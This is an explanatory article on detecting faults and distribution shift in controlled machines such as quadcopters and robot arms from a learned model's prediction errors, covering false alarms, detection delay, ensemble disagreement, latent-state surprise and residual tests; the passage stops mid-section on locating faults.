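# Detecting distribution shift from a learned model's prediction errors: false alarms and detection delay

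## How a prediction-error monitor works

A prediction-error monitor is a program that checks a controlled machine for signs that it or its surroundings have changed. It uses a model, learned from records of the machine at work, to predict what the sensors will read a moment later, then compares each prediction with the actual reading. The difference stays small while the machine behaves as it did in the records. If a sensor drifts, a motor weakens or the machine rolls onto ice, the errors grow, and the monitor raises an alarm once they pass a limit an engineer set beforehand.

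Distribution shift is a lasting difference between the conditions a model was trained under and the conditions it now meets. Normal operation means running under the training conditions with no fault or shift, and normal data are the records from it. A monitor can raise a false alarm during normal operation, or it can raise an alarm long after a shift began. Reducing either problem usually worsens the other, so the monitor's builder must decide how much delay to accept for a given rate of false alarms.

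The classical way to monitor a machine, which Isermann describes in *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, uses no model. It checks whether a measured output leaves a fixed range or follows a suspicious trend. For an aircraft, a climb at two metres per second is normal after a command to climb and alarming after a command to hover, but a fixed limit on climb speed treats the two cases alike. A model that takes the command as an input gives a different prediction for each command.

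### One pass through the loop

One example is a quadcopter, a small aircraft with four rotors. Its policy is the rule that turns the latest observations into the next command. The policy may be a hand-written controller or a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. *Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation* (2026) explains that equal speeds on all four rotors push the craft along its own vertical axis, so that it climbs, hovers or sinks, while differences in rotor speed make it roll, pitch or yaw.

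Suppose the craft is hovering and the policy commands a climb. The command goes to the motors, and a copy goes to the model together with the current state (speed, tilt, rate of rotation and so on). In this invented example, the model predicts that one step later, after 20 milliseconds, the craft will be climbing at 0.10 metres per second with no rotation. The sensors then measure 0.098 metres per second and almost no rotation, so the prediction error, or residual, for climb speed is 0.002 metres per second. The monitor combines the errors of all the variables into one anomaly score, for example by scaling them and averaging their sizes, and an alarm rule compares the score with a threshold. Here the score is low, so the monitor raises no alarm, and the next pass begins from the newly measured state.

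If a propeller chips and loses a fifth of its thrust, the same command from the same hover gives a climb speed of only 0.085 metres per second, and the craft starts to tip towards the damaged side. The model still predicts 0.10 metres per second and no tilt, which would have been right for the undamaged craft. Unlike a single bad reading, errors of this kind return at every step in which the rotors are working. Detecting them requires no special instrument. *A Unified Statistical Framework for Multicopter Propeller Damage Diagnosis* (2026) describes earlier work that found rotor faults in the residuals of models fitted to flight signals, using only the inertial sensors on board.

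A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and the command. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026) uses one that combines a physical model of the craft with a neural network that corrects it. Training minimises the gap between the predicted and measured next states, so it already computes the error that a monitor needs. World models are a wider class. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model as one that predicts how the task-relevant parts of the environment will evolve, given the history of an interaction and, optionally, a candidate series of actions. Many world models do this through a compressed internal, or latent, state, which makes them practical when the observations are camera images. Both kinds of model have the same role in the monitoring loop.

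The loop is much older than the learned models now used in it. In the 1970s control engineers applied statistical tests to the errors of Kalman filters, algorithms that predict the next measurement from a mathematical model and then use the actual measurement to correct their estimates. Mehra and Peschon (1971) proposed several such tests in *An innovations approach to fault detection and diagnosis in dynamic systems*, and by 1975 *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* listed them among other established methods. In *Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems*, Willsky (1984) described the general scheme, which is to predict measurements on the assumption that nothing has changed, subtract the predictions from the actual measurements, and treat residuals that are no longer small as a sign of failure. The idea reached reinforcement learning in 2006, when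 da Silva, Basso and colleagues, in *Dealing with Non-Stationary Environments Using Context Detection*, used errors in predicted states and rewards to recognise that an agent's environment had changed. In the 2020s researchers turned to world models, which developers had usually discarded after training. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, kept the world model running beside the trained policy as a monitor.

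### What can change, and how fast

A sensor fault changes the measurements, as when a gyroscope develops a constant offset. An actuator fault changes how the machine carries out commands. On quadcopters, these faults occur mainly in the motors and propellers, according to *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* (2025). A dynamics change alters how the machine itself responds, for instance because it has picked up a heavy load.

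In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) draw similar distinctions. They split one step of interaction into five components, including the observation mechanism, the implementation of the policy and the transition dynamics, and count a distribution shift only where at least one component has changed. These components match the engineers' terms only loosely, since a weak motor could count as a change in the implementation of the policy or in the dynamics. None of the studies they selected for comparison tested a change in the observation mechanism or in policy implementation, so robustness to "distribution shift" in that literature may be little evidence of robustness to broken sensors and motors.

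The kind of change affects when the errors appear. *Probing Invisible Actuation Shifts for Test-time Calibration of Visuomotor Policies* (2026) points out that a displaced camera alters every image, including the first, whereas a change in actuation can be observed only once the robot moves. For example, a quadcopter with a damaged propeller produces no error while it stands on the ground. A lasting sensor fault may produce a large error only briefly. If a position sensor suddenly starts reading half a metre too far east, a one-step prediction fails at the jump and then succeeds again, because each new prediction starts from the displaced reading.

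Changes also differ in how they develop over time. An abrupt change, such as a snapped propeller, divides the records cleanly into before and after. A gradual change, such as a bearing wearing out over weeks, may add so little error at each step that the score never stands out. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) found drifts that went undetected for this reason. A temporary disturbance may raise the error only briefly. When Domberg and Schildbach hit a flying quadcopter with a broomstick, the error peaked and then returned to its earlier level.

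A passing blow or gust is not a distribution shift by the definition above, because it causes no lasting change. An alarm on a gust is false if the engineer includes gusts in normal operation. The engineer has to decide this before anyone counts false alarms, or two people testing the same monitor will get different totals.

### False alarms and delay in twelve steps

A false alarm is an alarm during normal operation. Detection delay is the number of steps from the start of a shift to the alarm. A missed detection is a shift that produces no alarm during the test period. The made-up series below shows all three. The score at each step is the prediction error, and a motor begins to fail at step 8.

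| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the monitor raises a false alarm at step 4 and detects the fault at step 9, one step after onset. Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes the false alarm but delays detection until step 11, three steps after onset. At 1.2, the monitor raises no alarm and misses the fault. More elaborate rules, such as CUSUM, which adds up evidence over many steps, can improve the trade-off between false alarms and delay but can't eliminate it.

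Twelve steps are too few to measure how often false alarms occur. The usual measure is the average run length (ARL), the mean number of steps between false alarms in normal operation. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, call it the mean time to false alarm, and its reciprocal the false-alarm rate. They explain that "the probability of a false alarm" has no clear meaning when the time of the change is unknown and has no assigned probabilities. The chance of at least one false alarm grows with the length of the flight, so a probability is hard to use without a time span. At 50 steps a second, one false alarm an hour corresponds to an ARL of 180,000 steps. A monitor with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each step has an ARL of only 100 steps, or two seconds.

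A shift that the monitor never detects has no delay, so it can't be included in the average delay. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) averages the delay over successful runs only and also reports the number of successes. That number is necessary because a detector that usually misses the shift could still have a short average delay from a few lucky runs. One detector in the paper raised almost no alarms and also failed to find the shift reliably.

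### Measuring how far apart normal and shifted errors are

A shift is harder to detect when the errors after it resemble the errors before it. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how different the two distributions are. The evidence for a shift from one observation is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the shifted conditions to its probability under normal ones. The KL divergence is the average evidence per step after the shift. If the two distributions are bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and means a distance *d* apart, the divergence is *d*²/2.

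Veeravalli and Banerjee simulate a change that is hard to detect. The readings have a mean of 0 until step 500 and 0.1 afterwards, a difference too small to see in a plot. Their algorithm detects it at about step 1,000. The KL divergence between the distributions before and after the change is 0.005, so 500 steps provide 2.5 units of evidence on average, enough to multiply the odds in favour of a change by about twelve. If the mean had moved by 1, the divergence would have been 0.5, and five steps would have provided as much evidence.

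Papers on anomaly detection often report a simpler measure, AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen shifted step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The invented series has seven normal steps and five shifted ones, which make 35 pairs. The shifted step scores higher in 33 of them, so the AUROC is 0.94. AUROC does not depend on the threshold the engineer picks, so it does not measure the false alarms or delay of the finished monitor.

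A monitor can still detect a shift when its AUROC for single moments is low. In the example with the mean of 0.1, the AUROC is only 0.53, but accumulation eventually detects the change. Shifts this faint also occur in practice. *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (2026) reports AUROCs of only 0.44 to 0.60 on the weakest shifts for a score based on the overall size of the errors.

### Errors without a shift, and shifts without harm

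A large error has several possible causes besides a shift, and the most obvious is noise. Turbulence, for example, will occasionally cause large errors in even the best model of a quadcopter. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, distinguish randomness in the environment from uncertainty in the model, and only the uncertainty in the model shrinks with more training data.

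Some parts of normal operation are also harder to predict than others. Domberg and Schildbach trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a ball and hold it at a target. During a normal pick-up, the smoothed error peaked at about 1.5, then fell to about 0.4 once the ball was in place. They then tripled the elbow's gear ratio to imitate an actuator defect, and the error rose to about 1.0. A fixed threshold low enough to catch that defect would also have raised an alarm during the normal pick-up.

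Prediction errors can also come from a poor model. While a world model is still learning, its errors change even without a shift, and *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) warns that a fixed threshold then produces false alarms as the model learns. Even a finished model can fail in situations that its training data barely covered. A policy may steer the machine into such a situation although neither the machine nor its surroundings have changed, so Wibowo and colleagues do not treat model error as proof that the environment has changed.

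A real shift does not always harm performance. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) halved the gear ratio of a randomly chosen joint in a simulated walking figure. The figure fell repeatedly in some runs and walked on nearly unaffected in others. A shift can also harm performance while barely raising the average prediction error. When they put socks on the rear wheels of a model car, it slipped and spun in corners and its reward dropped by around 20%, but the prediction error averaged over all the variables hardly rose. After an alarm, someone must therefore still judge what the error means for the task, which requires knowledge of the machine beyond the error itself.

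## Choosing the predictive model and measuring its errors

The model limits which error scores an engineer can use. If a network outputs a single predicted state, the engineer can measure only the distance between that prediction and the observation. If it outputs a probability distribution, the engineer can also calculate how improbable the observation was. With several networks trained on the same data, the engineer can measure how much their predictions disagree, and with a world model that has a latent state, the engineer can compare the predicted latent state with the one inferred from the observation.

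Whatever its type, the model must not adapt to the fault it is supposed to reveal. Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues' *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) describes monitoring a robotic crane with a world model whose inputs include an estimate of the crane's current dynamics, such as the strength of each motor. The model was tested on 240 recorded runs, 160 of which included a collision or a weakened motor. Detection was scored by average precision, which is the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over many thresholds. A perfect score is 1, and a random signal scored 0.17. The prediction error scored 0.90 when the estimate was held at its normal value. The score fell to 0.81 when the estimate was updated as the crane's dynamics changed, probably because the model had begun to predict the faulty crane correctly.

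### One-step error

The simplest score is the squared one-step error:

*e*ₜ = Σⱼ (*x*ₜ,ⱼ − *x̂*ₜ,ⱼ)²

Here *x*ₜ,ⱼ is the reading of variable *j* at step *t*, and *x̂*ₜ,ⱼ is the prediction made one step earlier from the state and the command. The score is available as soon as the reading arrives.

The sum of squared errors depends heavily on units. If a quadcopter's model is routinely wrong about rotor speed by 50 revolutions per minute, that error adds 2,500 to the score. A tilt error of 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, is far more alarming but adds only 0.04. The usual remedy is to divide each variable's error by the typical size of that error in normal operation. In the full crane monitor, which combines the prediction error with a second score, this scaling raised average precision from 0.83 to 0.92. A further correction for correlations between variables made almost no difference.

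Sensor noise raises the one-step error even without a shift. It enters the calculation twice, because the model predicts from one noisy reading and the engineer compares that prediction with the next noisy reading. Beddow and colleagues recorded every crane run with an accurate motion-capture system and ordinary cameras. Three monitors that relied on prediction error alone lost a mean of 44% of their average precision when they used the camera data instead of the motion-capture data. One of them fell from 0.84 to 0.41.

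Prediction error also depends on the stage of the task, as it did in the robot arm's pick-up. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the errors of learned models typically rise late in an episode, particularly near contacts, so a fault introduced halfway through may appear to cause an increase that would have happened anyway.

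### Error over several steps

A model can also predict further ahead by treating its own prediction as the next starting state. The engineer then averages the error over *n* steps:

*e*ₜ = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*x̂*ₜ₊ᵢ − *x*ₜ₊ᵢ|, for *i* = 1 to *n*

The monitor can't compute this score until *n* steps after the prediction starts. With *n* = 16, a prediction started at step 100 covers steps 101 to 116, so the average isn't complete until the reading at step 116 arrives. At 50 steps a second, that is a delay of 0.32 seconds.

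Each prediction takes 16 steps to score, but the monitor still gets a new score at every step because an earlier prediction ends there. Suppose a fault first affects the reading at step 110. The prediction started at step 94 ends at that step, so one of its 16 terms contains the fault. By step 125, the fault is in all 16 terms of the latest completed prediction. The score therefore begins to rise immediately but takes 16 steps to show the fault's full effect.

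Longer predictions make some faults easier to see. If a position sensor jumps half a metre east, a one-step prediction reveals the fault only at the jump. Longer predictions that started before the jump remain wrong at every step after it, so the error averaged over 16 steps keeps rising until the last of them ends. The effects of small losses of thrust also add up over several steps. But so do the model's own small mistakes, so a long prediction can have a large error even in normal operation.

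The commands are another source of error. Future commands are unknown when the prediction starts, so Domberg and Schildbach let the policy choose commands for the predicted states. If the policy then chooses different commands on the real machine, the error grows even though the machine responds exactly as it did in training. An engineer could avoid this by storing the starting state and running the prediction *n* steps later with the commands the machine actually received. This would add no delay, since the score can't be computed until the readings arrive anyway.

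### Reward error and the first world-model traces

Many world models also predict the reward. Replacing the readings in the *n*-step formula with rewards gives the reward error:

*e*ₜ = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*r̂*ₜ₊ᵢ − *r*ₜ₊ᵢ|, for *i* = 1 to *n*

The reward prediction error can be calculated only if the machine still measures its reward after training. It is more closely related to the task than the observation error, since an error in a variable that doesn't matter to the task leaves the reward unchanged. Domberg and Schildbach recommend using the two errors together, because rewards can be rare or late.

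In their 2025 experiments, they trained agents with DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning method that learns a world model and a policy together, and computed the observation and reward errors over 16 steps. One agent controlled the Walker, a simulated two-legged figure. After 500 steps, they raised gravity by 50%. The figure fell to its knees and kept trying to stand, and the observation error rose with each fall. The reward error, which had been negligible before the change, also rose clearly. The model no longer predicted the height of the torso and the left leg accurately, but it still predicted the horizontal position of the right foot well.

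The discrepancies were more local in the simulated arm with the tripled elbow gear ratio. The largest was in the elbow's rotation speed. The wrist and the base of the arm changed little, but the ball began to bounce around in the gripper, which disturbed the fingertip sensors' readings.

The real quadcopter hit with a broomstick weighed 600 grams and was flying around the corners of a one-metre square. In a simulated version of the flight, the observation error stayed below 0.25 before the blow and then peaked above 0.5. In the real flight, the error fluctuated more throughout because the simulation had not matched the craft exactly, but the peak still stood out. The reward error fell slightly after the blow, so a monitor that used only that error would have missed it. The agent earned small rewards for approaching a corner and a large one for reaching it, so the effect of a blow on the reward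 error depended on where the craft was.

Some of their other changes affected the errors of individual variables but did not raise the average observation error above the noise. This is because averaging dilutes an increase in one variable's error. If a fault multiplies one of twelve equal errors by five and leaves the rest unchanged, the average rises by only a third.

Domberg and Schildbach present these results as plots of the error over time. They set no threshold and report neither false-alarm rates nor detection delays. The plots are good evidence that the errors respond to large changes, but they can't show how long detection would take at a given false-alarm rate. In 2026 the same researchers added a rule that raises an alarm at a deviation of more than three standard deviations from a rolling mean, but they again gave no false-alarm rate.

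### Noise and ignorance

Turbulence and missing training data can both cause large errors, but they need different scores. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data or imperfect learning. A quadcopter model trained without data from steep banked turns has epistemic uncertainty about them.

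A probabilistic model can allow for noise by predicting a mean *μ* and a variance *σ*² for each reading. If the predicted distribution is a bell curve, the negative log-likelihood of the actual reading *x* is:

−log *p*(*x*) = ½ [(*x* − *μ*)²/*σ*² + log *σ*² + log 2π]

The more improbable the reading, the higher the score. The first term is the squared error divided by the predicted variance, and this division can reverse the ranking of two errors. Consider two invented predictions of a quadcopter's climb speed:

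| | Error (m/s) | Predicted standard deviation (m/s) | Squared error | Squared error ÷ variance | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbulent air | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.0225 | 2.25 | −0.3 |
| Calm air | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0016 | 16 | 4.3 |

Judged by squared error, the reading in turbulence is 14 times as suspicious as the reading in calm air. Dividing each squared error by the predicted variance reverses the ranking and makes the reading in calm air seven times as suspicious. This ranking is right, because the reading in calm air lies four standard deviations from its prediction and the one in turbulence lies only one and a half.

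The log *σ*² term raises the score wherever the model predicts more noise, regardless of how accurate the prediction is. With the numbers above, a perfect prediction in turbulence scores as high as an error of 2.1 standard deviations in calm air. An engineer who sets one threshold for all conditions may therefore prefer the squared error divided by the predicted variance, which averages 1 in both calm air and turbulence if the predicted variances are correct.

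Beddow and colleagues used a similar score, the absolute error divided by the predicted standard deviation. Without the division, average precision fell from 0.90 to 0.88 on the motion-capture data and from 0.59 to 0.55 on the noisier camera data. The gain is small and depends on how accurate the predicted variance is. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) finds that the variances predicted by a common type of world model don't reliably match the actual noise. A model that underestimates the noise causes false alarms. The division can also hide a fault that drives the machine into states where the model predicts a very large variance.

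### Disagreement within an ensemble

The usual way to estimate ignorance is to train several networks on the same task, each from a different random start or a different sample of the data. Together they form an ensemble. If *M* networks make predictions *x̂*⁽¹⁾ to *x̂*⁽ᴹ⁾ with average *x̄*, their disagreement is the variance:

*u*ₜ = (1/*M*) Σₘ ‖*x̂*⁽ᵐ⁾ − *x̄*‖²

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the networks converge to the same predictions where they have data and differ where they have none. For a familiar state, five networks might predict climb speeds of 0.09, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.11 metres per second. For an unfamiliar state, they might predict −0.05, 0.02, 0.10, 0.18 and 0.25. The average is 0.10 in both cases, but the standard deviation is 17 times as large in the second. If each network also predicts a variance, the average of those variances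 estimates the noise, and the disagreement between the means estimates the uncertainty due to lack of data.

This score doesn't use the observation, so the monitor can calculate it before the next reading arrives, but it can also miss a fault completely. For example, the quadcopter with the chipped propeller is hovering when the policy commands a climb. All five networks learned from an undamaged craft, so they all wrongly predict 0.10 metres per second, and their disagreement stays close to zero. Disagreement rises only if the damage later tips the craft into a position that the training data did not cover. An ordinary but rare manoeuvre would raise it just as much.

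*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) treats disagreement among ensemble members as a sign of epistemic uncertainty and warns against using it alone as an anomaly score. A monitor can also compare the ensemble's predictions with the actual observation. The PEDM detector does this by sampling predictions from a probabilistic ensemble and scoring their errors.

Disagreement is also less reliable far from the training data, where it would be most useful. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a rank correlation between disagreement and prediction error of 0.68 when the system followed its usual policy, but only 0.03 when it took random actions.

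Berger and colleagues found a related problem in long predictions. They trained world models on four simulated control tasks and added an ensemble of five networks that predicted the next latent state. The models then started from unfamiliar states and predicted 50 steps without new observations. Disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level of familiar states, while the difference between the predicted and actual body positions kept growing. The predictions had drifted back towards situations common in the training data, where the networks agreed. This is a reason for a monitor to measure disagreement after each new observation rather than at the end of a long prediction. The long predictions also overestimated rewards, so a reward error over many steps can be high even without a shift.

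### Surprise in the latent state

Comparing predicted and actual images pixel by pixel is a poor way to find physical changes, since a moving shadow can alter more pixels than a failing joint. A latent world model offers an alternative. The Dreamer models use a recurrent state-space model, which stores a summary *h* of past observations and actions and describes the present with a latent state *z*. At each step it produces two distributions over *z*. The first, the prior *p*(*z* | *h*), uses only the history. The second, the posterior *p*(*z* | *h*, *x*), also uses the new image *x*. The score is the KL divergence between them:

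*s*ₜ = KL[*p*(*z* | *h*, *x*) ‖ *p*(*z* | *h*)]

Bayesian surprise measures how far a single observation moves the model's estimate of the present. It uses the same formula as the KL divergence introduced earlier, which compared the errors of a shifted system with those of a normal one.

Suppose one part of the latent state records whether a door is open or closed. If the prior gives "open" a probability of 90% and the posterior gives it 88%, the divergence is 0.002. If the image instead moves the posterior to 10%, the divergence is 1.76. Computing the divergence requires no extra training, because the world model is already trained to minimise it.

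A chance event can raise the score as much as a fault can. If a door opens at random, even a perfect prior can't predict when, so the image will be informative every time. The score also tends to be high in the first few steps of an episode, when the model has little history. A change in appearance can also affect the score.

Appearance can have a large effect on prediction error even in advanced video models. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) studied a related score, the distance between predicted and observed latent features. Changing the colours in a video altered this error although the simulated physics stayed the same, and in one set of videos a lasting colour change lowered it.

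Another experiment used videos of a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or a hole. The sphere then stopped or kept falling, and only one of these outcomes was physically possible in each setting. The model's average error was higher for stopping in both settings, even though stopping was correct above the platform. A threshold chosen on separate videos flagged about 69% of the physically possible clips. Engineers who want to detect mechanical faults from images should therefore test the error score with harmless changes in colour and lighting before relying on it.

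### An inequality in place of a threshold

Every score so far needs a threshold. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, object that choosing one requires some idea of the changes to come, and propose a limit that the world model calculates for itself at each step. They use DreamerV2 and raise an alarm whenever this inequality fails:

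KL[*p*(*z* | *h*, *x*) ‖ *p*(*z* | *h*)] ≤ KL[*p*(*z* | *h*, *x*) ‖ *p*(*z* | *h*₀)] − KL[*p*(*z* | *h*, *x*) ‖ *p*(*z* | *h*₀, *x*)]

*h*₀ is an empty history. Each term measures the distance from the full estimate, which uses both history and image, to an estimate that lacks one or both. The left side is the surprise from the previous formula, where only the image is missing. On the right, the first term leaves out both and the second leaves out only the history, so the right side measures how much the image alone improves on having no information.

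In an invented example of a normal step, the estimate made without any information is 12 units from the full estimate, and the estimate from the image alone is 4 units from it. The limit is 12 − 4 = 8, and the surprise is only 1, so there is no alarm. After a change, predictions from the history become poor and the surprise rises to 9. The unfamiliar image is also harder to interpret alone, so the image-only estimate is now 7 units from the full one, and the limit falls to 12 − 7 = 5. The surprise now exceeds the limit, which triggers the alarm.

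If the estimate from the image alone is further from the full estimate than the estimate made with no information, the right side is negative. A KL divergence can't be negative, so the inequality fails.

The inequality has a plausible motivation but no general proof. Training makes the left side small, and in the normal environments that Zollicoffer and colleagues tested, the right side stayed larger once the model had learned. Early in training the left side was larger, and the detector flagged everything. They acknowledge that KL divergence lacks some properties of an ordinary distance, so the inequality can fail without any change in the environment. The method also has no threshold, so an engineer cannot accept more false alarms in return for a shorter delay.

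For comparison, they built a second detector, PP-Mare, that turns the prior and the posterior back into images and averages the absolute difference over all *N* pixels:

(1/*N*) Σᵢ |*x̂*ᵢ(prior) − *x̂*ᵢ(posterior)| ≤ *λ*

The detector raises an alarm when the average exceeds *λ*, which the user must tune. They also tested RIQN, an ensemble detector from *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) that applies CUSUM to prediction errors. They tuned both competitors for each environment.

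### What the KL bound achieved

Zollicoffer and colleagues trained agents in unchanged environments and then altered the environments without retraining the agents. They used MiniGrid (a small grid world with a locked door), four Atari games, and four simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control suite, observed through images. They measured false positives in the unchanged environments. Average delay error is the average number of steps between the first visible sign of the change and the alarm. The AUROC for the KL method uses only the surprise on the left side of the inequality, so it evaluates that score, not the alarm rule.

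The KL bound had a false-positive rate of 0.01 or less in every environment. PP-Mare's rate reached 0.03 in MiniGrid and 0.04 in the Atari game Boxing, and stayed at 0.01 or below in the other games. RIQN's rate was 0.52 in MiniGrid and averaged 0.31 on Atari and 0.28 on DeepMind Control, with a maximum of 0.68 on the task of balancing a pole on a cart.

These rates are hard to convert into an average run length because it is unclear from the metric's definition whether they are per step or per episode. If they are per step, even a rate of 0.01 would mean frequent false alarms.

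The table below includes some of the best and worst results for the KL bound. Each cell gives the average delay error in steps, then the AUROC.

| Change | KL bound | PP-Mare | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid: agent teleported at random | ≤0.01; 0.99 | 0.08; 0.96 | 6.29; 0.95 |
| MiniGrid: lava around the goal | 0.11; 0.73 | 0.17; 0.77 | ≤0.01; 0.76 |
| Atari Kangaroo: sudden switch to another floor | 9.9; 0.79 | 85.2; 0.28 | 166.3; 0.54 |
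| Atari Boxing: one arm disabled | 52.6; 0.71 | 22.5; 0.61 | 347.5; 0.51 |
| Control, Walker: much longer thigh | ≤0.01; ≥0.99 | 7.2; 0.80 | 7.8; 0.72 |
| Control, Walker: smaller increase in friction | 17.3; 0.96 | 2.4; 0.94 | 10.6; 0.70 |
| Control, cart and pole: weak image noise | 24.1; 0.85 | 61.3; 0.60 | 3.7; ≥0.99 |
| Control, quadruped: strong joint damping | 112.9; 0.51 | 52.9; 0.42 | 103.0; 0.49 |

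On Atari, the KL bound detected shifts fastest in 10 of 12 tests and had the highest or joint-highest AUROC in all 12. In MiniGrid, most delays were below one step, so the differences between detectors don't matter much.

On DeepMind Control, the KL score had the highest AUROC in 16 of 24 tests, but the KL bound was the fastest detector in only 7 and tied for fastest in one more. PP-Mare and RIQN were each fastest in 8. RIQN was the fastest to detect weak image noise on all four bodies. As Zollicoffer and colleagues point out, some of its speed probably came from its many false alarms, since a detector that raises alarms constantly will soon raise one after a change.

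That explanation doesn't cover PP-Mare, whose average false-positive rate on DeepMind Control was also 0.01 or less. When friction increased slightly for the Walker, PP-Mare detected the change after 2.4 steps and the KL bound after 17.3, although their AUROCs were nearly equal. The KL score separated normal from shifted steps well, so a tuned threshold on it might have detected the change sooner than the bound did. When the quadruped's joint damping increased, which changes how its body responds, all three scores performed at or below chance, so no threshold on them would have helped much.

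The KL bound was also faster to compute than RIQN, by about 500 times on Atari and 1,300 times on DeepMind Control. Its detection delay depended on the world model. In the Atari game Freeway, the version based on DreamerV2 detected three changes almost immediately, while a version adapted for IRIS, a transformer-based world model, took 3 to 13 steps. A third type of world model, the diffusion model, generates images directly and has no latent distributions to compare, so Zollicoffer and colleagues had to use PP-Mare with it.

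In the last MiniGrid test, the researchers disabled the goal and counted only contact with it as a real change. The KL bound's accuracy was 0.49, because it also flagged ordinary views that were missing from its training data. The agent had always walked from left to right and had never needed to look at the back of the door. When the researchers trained it from both sides of the map, accuracy rose to 0.91.

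## Using the pattern of errors to find weak faults and locate them

Most of the scores described so far measure the size of the errors and discard their sign and direction. A weak fault may hardly change the size of the errors but still push them in the same direction at every step. That direction can also show which part has failed.

### Testing the mean, size and correlation of the errors

If a Kalman filter's model is correct, its errors are white noise, meaning that they average zero and each is unrelated to the ones before it. Willsky explains that a wrong model breaks this pattern because its mistakes also affect the errors. An engineer can test the mean, size and correlation of the errors separately.

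*Model-Based Detection of Anomalous Events in Submarine Cables* (2026) tests the mean. It averages the last *M* errors and computes:

*T* = *M* *ē*ᵀ *S*⁻¹ *ē*

Here *ē* is the average error and *S* is the covariance of the errors in normal operation. With a single sensor, *T* is *M* times the squared average error divided by the variance. If the errors are white and follow a bell curve, *T* has a chi-square distribution, which is the distribution of a sum of squares of independent bell-curve variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The number of squares is its degrees of freedom. With one sensor, *T* has one degree of freedom and exceeds 3.84 in 5% of normal windows.

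The size test adds up the squared errors, each divided by its variance. For a window of 50 errors from one sensor, the sum averages 50 in normal operation and exceeds 67.5 in 5% of windows.

If a fault moves the mean of those 50 errors by 0.3 standard deviations, it adds 4.5 on average to both statistics. This is a large increase for *T*, which averages only 1 in normal operation, and the mean test raises an alarm in about 56% of faulty windows. The size test raises an alarm in only about 12%, because the increase is small compared with the sum of squares' normal fluctuation of about 10. The size test is better when a fault makes a sensor noisier without biasing it.

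For the correlation test, the engineer multiplies each error by the next one, averages the products and divides by the variance. With 100 white errors, the result falls between −0.2 and 0.2 about 95% of the time. The test can reveal a slow swing in the errors that averages to zero and hardly changes their size.

Errors can also be correlated without a fault. *An Adaptive Kalman Filter that Learns the Coloring Dynamics* (2026) proves that, for linear systems with constant dynamics and white sensor noise, the Kalman filter's errors are white only if the disturbances acting on the system are white too. When gusts last several seconds, the errors of a quadcopter's filter are therefore correlated. *On the optimality of Kalman Filter for Fault Detection* (2023) notes that residuals from methods other than the Kalman filter are typically correlated, which makes them harder to test.

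Ignoring the correlation between errors causes false alarms. If the correlation is 0.5 between neighbouring errors and halves with each further step, the variance of an average over a long window is three times what it would be for white noise. The limit of 3.84 then produces a false alarm in 26% of normal windows instead of 5%. For such data, *Model-Based Detection of Anomalous Events in Submarine Cables* recommends setting the limit from recorded errors or removing the correlation first.

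### Which checks react to which fault

To locate a fault, an engineer needs several errors that respond to different faults. *Optimally Robust Redundancy Relations for Failure Detection in Uncertain Systems* (Lou, Willsky and Verghese, 1983) gives a check for a machine with a velocity sensor and an acceleration sensor. Over a short step, the change in velocity should equal the acceleration times the length of the step. The check works even in a much more complicated machine, because it needs no model of the rest.

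Consider an invented example, a motorised cart on a level track with a position sensor and a velocity sensor. A model predicts the cart's acceleration from the motor command. With a reading every 0.1 seconds, the engineer can make three comparisons:

- **Position and velocity sensors:** the distance covered in one step, minus the average velocity reading times 0.1 s.
- **Velocity sensor and model:** the change in the velocity reading, minus the predicted acceleration times 0.1 s.
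- **Position sensor and model:** the change in the distance covered from one step to the next, minus the predicted acceleration times 0.01 s².

All three are zero in normal operation, apart from noise. The table shows how four faults affect them when the predicted acceleration is 1 m/s².

| Fault | Position and velocity sensors | Velocity sensor and model | Position sensor and model |
|---|---|---|---|
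| Position reading drifts forward by 0.05 m/s | +0.005 m at every step | No reaction | At onset only |
| Velocity reading is 0.05 m/s too low | +0.005 m at every step | At onset only | No reaction |
| Motor loses 20% of its force | No reaction | −0.02 m/s at every step | −0.002 m at every step |
| Load makes the cart 25% heavier | No reaction | −0.02 m/s at every step | −0.002 m at every step |

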